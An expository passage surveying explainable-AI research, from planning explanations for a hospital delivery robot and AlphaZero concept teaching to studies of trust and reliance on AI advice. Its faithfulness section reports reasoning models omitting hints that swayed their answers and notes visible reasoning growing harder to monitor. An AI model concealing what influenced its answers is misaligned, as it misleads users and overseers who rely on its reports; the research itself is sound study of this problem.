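Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. If π is the footbridge route, its cost is 12 in both models. C\* is also 12 in the robot's model, because no other route is open, but it is 8 in the nurse's model.

An explanation is complete if, once the user accepts it, the plan is the best one in the user's model. In symbols, C(π, M′) = C\*(M′), where M′ is the updated model. Telling the nurse all three facts would be complete but longer than necessary. Once the nurse knows that the lift is broken, the footbridge is the fastest remaining route, at 12 minutes rather than 14. The other two facts would not help without this one, because the lift would still seem to take 8 minutes. "The lift is broken" is therefore the minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that is complete.

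A simpler program might correct only the user's beliefs about the steps in the plan. It would give the nurse no explanation, because the nurse is right about the footbridge but wrong about a route the robot did not take.

### A fact that reopens the doubt

Suppose a colleague then mentions the new basement door. The nurse now thinks the basement takes 10 minutes, so the 12-minute route looks wrong again, even though everything the nurse has learned is true.

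| What the nurse knows | Best route in the nurse's model | Does the footbridge look right? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | Lift, 8 minutes | No |
| The lift is broken | Footbridge, 12 minutes | Yes |
| The lift is broken and the basement has a new door | Basement, 10 minutes | No |
| The lift is broken and the basement is closed | Footbridge, 12 minutes | Yes |
| All three facts | Footbridge, 12 minutes | Yes |

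A monotonic explanation remains complete no matter which of the remaining differences between the models the user later discovers. The minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one with this property. In this example, it is "The lift is broken and the basement is closed". It has to include the closure, because otherwise a user who later learned about the door would doubt the solution again. It can leave out the door, because a shorter route through a closed basement is no use.

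Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before it moves. A user who doesn't know this will think tucking the arm is a waste of time. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But the user may later learn that moving also requires crouching. The plan then seems to lack a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. The minimally monotonic explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. This explanation doesn't contain the minimally complete one, so a program can't always produce it by starting with the short version and adding to it.

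The short explanation is probably enough for a nurse waiting for one delivery, while someone who will work with the robot for years may prefer the monotonic one. Doctors similarly tell patients less than they tell other doctors.

### Finding the missing facts

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model, corrects one thing at a time and plans again after each correction. It tries the smallest sets of corrections first and stops when the original plan is the best one. To find a minimally monotonic explanation, it starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of facts that the user could safely remain wrong about, and the explanation consists of the rest.

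With *n* differences between the models, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets of corrections, or eight for the hospital and 1,024 for ten differences. In tests on standard planning problems with ten differences, Chakraborti and colleagues found that minimally complete explanations contained one to three facts and minimally monotonic ones contained one to five. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five facts, so a short explanation does not always exist. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

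The method also requires an accurate description of what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the program has one, though in practice it would have to learn or guess the user's beliefs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later work on explanations that suit several possible users at once. For example, if the robot's software can't determine whether the nurse has heard about the basement door, it can mention both the lift and the closure, so that the explanation works either way. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users may find one explanation more valuable than another even when both are equally short.

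Model reconciliation moves the user's beliefs towards the planner's model, even when that model is wrong. Suppose a technician has repaired the lift but nobody has updated the robot's map. The explanation "The lift is broken" would still be complete, and a nurse who believed it would accept a route that is four minutes too long. But the nurse also learns from the explanation what to check. A nurse who has just used the lift can correct the map, and Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the robot's model changes instead of the user's.

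### Taking the route people expect

A planner can avoid having to explain its plan by choosing the one the user expects, even if it is less efficient. Suppose that a week later the basement has reopened, and the nurse now knows that the lift is still broken. The nurse has not heard about the new door and expects the robot to take the 12-minute footbridge route. The robot can take the footbridge, or it can take the 10-minute basement route and explain the door.

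Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a program that makes this choice. It considers pairs of a plan π and an explanation E that make the plan the best one in the user's updated model, and picks the pair with the lowest value of

|E| + α × (C(π, M<sub>R</sub>) − C\*(M<sub>R</sub>)).

Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, M<sub>R</sub> is the robot's model, and the term in brackets is the extra cost of not taking the best plan. The designer sets α, which is the number of facts worth explaining to save one unit of cost. For the nurse, the basement route scores 1 and the footbridge 2α, so the robot should take the basement route and explain its choice if α is more than 0.5. A low α suits a robot in a collapsed building that can send very little data.

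The formula covers only one plan at a time, so it overstates the effort of explaining. If the robot makes the trip 20 times a day, taking the footbridge wastes 40 minutes every day, but the nurse has to learn about the door only once.

Sometimes the robot cannot carry out the plan the user expects. In one of the paper's examples, a rescue robot's commander has a map from before a building collapsed and expects the robot to take a route that rubble now blocks. The robot can clear some other rubble and take a fairly similar route, in which case it must tell the commander one fact, that the expected path is blocked. It can also take a quicker route through fallen walls, but then it must tell the commander three facts.

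The program also produced plans for a mock rescue mission in which 27 people judged routes on a map. For each kind of plan, the table gives the average cost and the average number of facts required. The last column applies the formula as if all three plans were options for the same mission.

| Plan | Cost | Facts to explain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 1 + 3α |
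| Expected by the user | 16 | 0 | 10.5α |

The expected plan has the lowest score when α is below about 0.13, the compromise when α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan when α is above 0.5. Avoiding explanations altogether nearly triples the plan's cost, but explaining a single fact avoids most of that increase.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution, but also note that people are not perfect planners. Model reconciliation assumes that users can work out the best plan from what they know. It therefore can't help a delivery driver who shares the planner's map and goal but has not compared the possible orders of stops, because there is no difference between their models to reconcile.

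### "Why this and not that?"

Software can help by comparing its solution with the one the user had in mind. Fox, Long and Magazzeni observe in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that "Why did you do that?" often means "I would have done something else". They warn against obvious answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal". Their method follows the plan to the point where the user disagrees, inserts the user's action, plans again from there and compares the results.

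If the driver asks why the van does not visit Ana first, the planner fixes Ana as the first stop, finds the best route from there and reports that this route is 4 km longer. The planner doesn't need a model of the driver's beliefs, because the question already specifies the alternative.

After Ana, the van's best route is to turn round and drive west, much as it would have done anyway. The driver may feel that this was not a fair test of the idea. Fox and colleagues foresee that a planner may simply undo the user's suggestion, so they propose preventing the planner from returning to the point where the user stepped in and letting the user insert more than one step. The driver could then ask about visiting both Ana and Cora before Ben.

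Sometimes no plan includes the action the user asks about. If the nurse asks why the robot does not take the lift, the planner finds that the robot can only use a working lift. The software again answers that the lift is broken, but this time it does not have to infer what the nurse believes.

A question can also reveal a mistake. If the user's suggestion leads to a cheaper plan, the original was not the best, or the planner may have been minimizing something other than cost. Fox and colleagues note that several planners for complex problems can minimize the total time a plan takes, but almost none can minimize other measures such as cost. A user who asks whether the plan is the cheapest may find that it isn't, and the explanation is that the software minimized time instead.

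If the suggestion is worse, though, the user learns little about the other alternatives. A driver with twenty customers could ask questions for years without covering every possible order of visits. The comparison also depends on the planner finding a good way to continue from the user's suggestion. If it doesn't, its own plan will look better than it is.

Other odd actions make sense only in light of later steps. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, hours before this was useful. The change helped the network meet peak demand in the evening, when it would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. If a user asks "Why now?", the answer is the later step that the reversal makes possible.

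In a study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), most of users' questions about plans were contrastive, meaning they asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The paper sorts these questions into seven types and turns each question into an extra restriction on the planning problem, such as a ban on a certain action. But *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) cautions that the same question can need different explanations in different contexts, and that comparisons may not suit every question.

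### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Planners can give these explanations because their models consist of facts and actions that people can name. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has no such model. Its knowledge is spread across the numerical settings of a neural network. It can report that one move gives better chances than another, but a player who thinks the move is a mistake wants to know why it gives better chances.

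In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that people could learn. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. The sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present.

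To find such weights without human labels, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred sequence a total at least as high as those of the rejected sequences at every step. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the preferred sequence's total had to be at least as low. The method also favoured lists in which most weights were zero, to keep each concept simple.

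The researchers then removed concepts that were not useful or not new. To test usefulness, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating each concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each concept better than patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

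Four leading grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with the move sequences AlphaZero had calculated, but with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

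| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move looks pointless, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

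The study had only four grandmasters, and all of them received the training, so it can't show how much they would have improved by studying other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

It is still a demanding test of an explanation. Langley and colleagues had proposed judging explanations by whether people could predict what an agent would do in new situations, and the grandmasters had to make such predictions. But the grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody has put the concepts into words that other players could check. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only roughly, as using an opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term aims, and say their description may be incomplete.

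Existing chess vocabulary may not be enough to describe what these programs have learned. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

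### Programs that people can read

Some searches avoid this difficulty by returning a program instead of a move or a design. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (*Nature*, 2024) introduced one such system, FunSearch. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system described earlier, is another. The user normally supplies the evaluator that scores each of its programs. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's uses include scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits.

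An invented example shows what an engineer can learn from such a program. Suppose a search finds a rule for assigning jobs to computers in a data centre. The rule scores each computer by taking its spare memory in gigabytes and subtracting 1.7 times its number of spare processors, then sends the job to the computer with the lowest score. Computer A has 20 gigabytes and 4 processors to spare, so it scores 20 − 6.8 = 13.2. Computer B has 30 gigabytes and 12 processors to spare, so it scores 30 − 20.4 = 9.6 and gets the job.

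An engineer who expected the job to go to A, the fuller computer, can see why it went to B, predict where the next job will go, and notice that the rule ignores network speed. If the program contained a shortcut, such as copying the answer from the test, a careful reader could find it too.

But the program does not show why 1.7 is a good number. The number may reflect the typical needs of the company's jobs, or just a quirk in the week of data the search used. To find out, the engineer would have to try other numbers and test the rule on other weeks. The code also leaves out the thousands of programs the search rejected, so it does not show whether a simpler rule would have worked almost as well.

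Readable code can still look wrong, as AlphaDev's sorting shortcut did, and the search does not necessarily favour code that is easy to follow. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve ranks programs by the evaluator's score and uses properties such as length and complexity to keep the population varied. Users could make the evaluator reward shorter programs, but that would trade performance for readability, much as the hospital robot gives up time for explanations.

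Reading the final program may also come too late to be the main safeguard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints they needed to guide it to valid solutions.

### Is the explanation true of the system?

When people can read the code that a program runs, they can check any explanation of the program against it. But a language model generates the explanation of its own reasoning as text, which may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its result.

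Researchers can test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that suggested the answer someone wanted (53.9%). A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

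People who read only the final answer see even less. In a simpler count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. In earlier work on the same responses, three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Reasoning that mentions no improper influence is more reassuring if the model usually reports such influences when they occur. Suppose, as an invented example, that an improper influence affects 20% of a model's answers, and the model never reports one that was absent. If it reports 90% of real influences, the chance that an answer was affected when its reasoning mentions no influence is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%. If it reports only 40%, the chance is 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 13%, not much lower than the 20% before the user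 read the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a huge computation has to omit things. In their experiments on three smaller models, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the hint test. They then tested those explanations in other ways, for example by replacing the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of those explanations were faithful by another test.

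They also asked the models each question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference. So brevity seems to explain some omissions, but others persist even when the question is repeated.

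An incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one to a person deciding whether to accept a surprising answer. Suppose a model recommends an unusual dose and explains that the patient has weak kidneys. This may be true and may have influenced the recommendation. But if the model also relied on an old note in the file from a doctor who preferred that dose, the user needs to know about the note.

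The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what the most advanced AI systems are doing.

Planners have an advantage here, because model reconciliation takes every correction from the model the planner used. But designers have to require this. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could otherwise generate explanations that are false according to its own model. If the robot took the footbridge because of a software fault, "The lift is broken" would make the route look right to the nurse even if the lift worked.

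How much faithfulness matters depends on what people want the explanation for. If a language model explains why a sorting routine works, a programmer can check the argument, and it doesn't matter whether the model found the routine that way. Faithfulness matters when people use the explanation to judge whether the system considered the right things, as with the dose.

People can test such an explanation by changing the fact it gives as the reason. If the nurse marks the lift as working and the robot still takes the footbridge, the broken lift was not the whole reason. A doctor can remove the kidney results from the file, ask again and see whether the dose changes. Finding an influence that the explanation leaves out is harder, because the doctor would first have to suspect that the old note mattered.

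## Do explanations help people accept correct surprises and reject wrong ones?

An explanation can be true and address the right doubt without making people better at deciding what to do. Researchers have run several experiments in which robots do something unexpected for a good reason, but most measure only how much people trust the robot afterwards.

### Trust after a robot does something unexpected

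Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned search path and then, in the next video, left it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four ways of handling the explanation after the deviation. Once the robot had left the path, participants trusted it less and rated its ability, benevolence and integrity lower. They also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. Trust fell least when the robot explained the deviation by citing something it had detected in its surroundings. Such an explanation, like "The lift is broken", gives observers a fact they lack.

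In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through the game, the robot refused to come. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, the robot was helping a person the player could not see, and it was available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

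| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The robot's reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason hardly reduced the initial fall in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. The benefit was much smaller on a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the reason and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Only the fall without the reason was statistically significant, but the two falls are so similar that they are weak evidence of any difference between the groups.

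Players could not check the robot's reason. If the robot had been idle and sent the same message, they would have seen the same thing, and their trust would presumably have recovered just as well. Lyons and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. Both experiments measure how much people trust a robot, not whether explanations help them tell right behaviour from wrong.

Sometimes an explanation should lower trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had participants follow a virtual human or robot that warned them of danger on a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, their partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error restored participants' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Explaining the choice restored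 only the ratings of ability, for both kinds of partner. People who learn that their guide puts speed before their safety have good reason to keep trusting it less.

Explanations don't always raise trust, even when the system has behaved well. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received a full explanation of each action, some a shorter contrastive one and some none. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can put people off.

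Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But in one scenario people preferred the full explanation, possibly because the contrastive one answered the wrong question. It explained why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn.

The benefit of an explanation may also fade as people watch the system work. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while watching for a small robot to enter certain squares on a map. Half learned beforehand that the robot was supposed to avoid those squares. This helped them focus on the game in the first two trials, but by the third the difference was no longer significant. The trust questionnaires did not detect the effect.

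### Counting good and bad decisions

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the software. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer a question, see the software's advice and then answer again.

*Relative AI reliance* is the percentage of times a person switched to correct advice after giving a wrong first answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the percentage of times a person kept a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. Someone who always recognized the better answer would score 100% on both.

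In an invented example, a dispatcher chooses 100 routes, sees the planner's choices and then decides whether to use her own or the planner's for each. The last three columns show how many decisions are right with no explanation, with explanations that make every route sound good, and with explanations that reveal some of the planner's mistakes.

| Dispatcher's first choice | Planner's choice | Cases | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
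|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total right** | | **100** | **72** | **74** | **81** |
| Relative AI reliance | | | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | | | 70% | 50% | 85% |

With the persuasive explanations, the dispatcher makes two more right decisions but is no better at telling good advice from bad. Acceptance rises by 20 percentage points for both right routes (from 60% to 80%) and wrong ones (from 30% to 50%). The total improves only because the planner is right in 30 of the 50 disagreements where either it or the dispatcher is right. If the planner were right in 20 of them, the same explanations would reduce the dispatcher's right decisions from 73 to 71.

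If an experiment reports only total accuracy, readers can therefore mistake an explanation that merely persuades people for one that helps them see whether the software is right. The two measures distinguish these explanations in the cases that matter for unexpected solutions, where the person and the software disagree. But they don't measure how strongly the person disagreed, and a dispatcher who was guessing will give up their first choice more easily than one who thinks the planner has made a mistake.

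### Explanations that persuade

In the influential 2021 paper *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

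Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

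Later experiments have often found the pattern that Bansal and colleagues described. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the two measures to compare several kinds of explanation. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Examples seem to have helped people take good advice, but also led them to take more bad advice. The ranges are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

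*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with two forms of advice, a single recommendation and one broken down by type of input. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 3.8 points with the broken-down advice. However, people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

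### An explanation or the original text?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check whether an AI has extracted a fact correctly from an article. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly taken from articles about threatened species, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third read an explanation written by a language model.

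The first three rows of the table give the groups' averages, and the last two are estimates worked out from them.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

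To get the estimates, let *b* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Acceptance and accuracy both include the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3*b* − 0.3(1 − *b*) = 0.6*b* − 0.3

For the explanation group, this gives 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.6*b* − 0.3, so *b* is about 0.6. People who read explanations therefore missed about 60% of the errors.

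The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the explanation group made up for most of the missed errors by accepting nearly all the right answers. The explanation group was also just as confident as the others. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the explanation group would make the most correct judgments, about 95% compared with 90% for the full-article group and 84% for the passages group. It would still miss the most errors, which would matter if one error could do great harm.

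The explanations in this experiment were one-sided. Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. They told participants only that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation that fairly considered both sides might have done less damage. But software that explains its own solution is often in the same position as this model, because it must account for a result it has already chosen.

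People who saw passages also rejected more right answers than people who had the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. When answers combined information from several parts of an article, people judged them significantly better with the full text than with the explanations.

People who already doubt an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations were fairly small and don't show which came first. Still, an odd-looking solution may be safer than a plausible wrong one, because people may be more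 likely to check it.

### What people look for in an explanation

Expert quiz players can judge explanations in a field they know well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems and competed in 24 matches. On part of each quiz, the human players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

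The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random from the two. By the researchers' count, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%.

These low rates are weak evidence of how people handle surprises, because in about half the cases the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs. In those cases, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Correcting a mistake was much harder when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer. They then failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

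Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included signs that the AI had understood the question (76% accuracy) and coherent reasoning (72%). The players' choices were easier to predict from superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation relied on specific evidence, was among the six best predictors of both.

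Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues in the question. Players can check such clues against the question themselves. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so easier questions or better AI systems could account for part of the difference. Players also rarely mentioned explanations as the reason for changing an answer. Using match recordings, the researchers attributed 54.8% of revisions to agreement between the two AIs, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge and 4.4% to explanations.

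### Does it matter if the explanation is correct?

An explanation that misdescribes how a system works should be less useful than a faithful one, but people may not notice the difference. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI. The AI sorted wavy lines into two classes, depending on whether the researchers had added a peak or a valley somewhere along the line. Each line already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed an explanation to know where to look. The explanation was a coloured band highlighting part of the line.

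One group saw the band centred on the feature that determined the class, while the others saw it shifted to overlap the feature by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's classification after each one, then predicted its classification of 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the real feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
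| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct could have been due to chance. Even with a completely correct explanation, some people predicted very well while others did little better than guess, and only 14 of 51 could describe the feature that the AI used.

People's ratings of the explanation tracked their performance only when the explanation was fully correct, so those who received a misplaced band could not rely on their feeling of having understood. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI, so the experiment shows how faithfulness affects understanding rather than reliance. But someone who has learned the wrong rule from an explanation is likely to have trouble noticing when the system makes a mistake.

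Nonsensical explanations can also reduce trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) showed people programs that judged whether tweets were offensive. The programs were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and some highlighted words to explain their judgments. Highlighting random words lowered trust in the 76% program, but highlighting the words that had influenced its judgments did not. Either kind of highlighting lowered trust in the 97% program. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and truthful explanations did not persuade people to trust the 3% program.

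### Learning from results

Explanations helped most clearly in an experiment where people soon found out whether the advice was right. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill), participants searched buildings in a simulated town after a robot went ahead and reported whether each one was safe. They could put on protective gear, which took time, or go in without it, which would be fatal if there was danger inside. Some worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. Those with the faulty robot discovered its mistakes when they entered.

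With the faulty robot, people made the right decision 71.9% of the time when they received no explanation, 91.9% when the robot stated how confident it was, and 87.0% when it reported what each sensor had detected. People could learn to be careful when confidence was low, or when the microphone picked up unfriendly voices but the camera showed nothing. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference, and people who received none made the right decision 93.4% of the time.

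The faulty robot's explanations helped because they differed between its good and bad reports. The confidence figure did not show how the robot worked, although people who received it felt that they understood the robot's decisions. Unlike the sensor reports, it would not have helped them discover that the camera was broken.

Most studies give people less chance to learn from mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

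Berger and colleagues measured the difference in performance between the team and its better member in standard deviations. When people received explanations but no feedback, the team did 0.31 worse, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.48 worse. When they received both, the team did 0.30 better, but the plausible range runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better, so there may be no benefit. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

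This suggests that people need feedback to find out which explanations accompany good advice. The evidence is tentative, since none of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The quiz tournament fits the pattern. When the two AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one in 27.1% of cases at first and 75.0% by the end.

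Feedback is harder to get for unexpected solutions. A quiz team learns the right answer within a minute, but surprising doses of medicine are rare, and their results are slow to appear.

Averaged over many experiments, explanations add little to the benefit of advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People did better with explained advice than with no help, but only slightly better than with the same kind of advice unexplained. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. However, the average effect can be close to zero even if explanations help in some situations and harm in others.

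### When workers override the software

*Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions. A warehouse worker who follows odd advice has to deal with the consequences, while a participant in an online study loses little by following it.

Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang and colleagues studied such workers in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022). In warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software specified which box packers should use and how they should arrange the items. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by taking a larger box. Sometimes they had information the software lacked and a better solution. In other cases the software's plan would have worked, but packers found it too difficult or were unwilling to follow it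 exactly.

The researchers trained a program to predict which packages would lead packers to switch to a larger box, and had the software recommend a larger box for these from the start rather than try to explain its plans. In a randomized trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% for these packages, and packing them took 4.5% less time on average. Like a robot that takes the route its user expects, the software chose a plan that was less efficient in theory but that people were more likely to follow. The larger box may be the better choice anyway when a worker would need several attempts to fit everything into the smaller one.

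Delivery drivers also depart from planned routes, partly because they know about parking, traffic and customers' habits. In 2021 Amazon and MIT published data on thousands of real routes and challenged researchers to build software that learns from experienced drivers' choices. If explanations had persuaded the drivers to follow every planned route, the software would have had no such choices to learn from.

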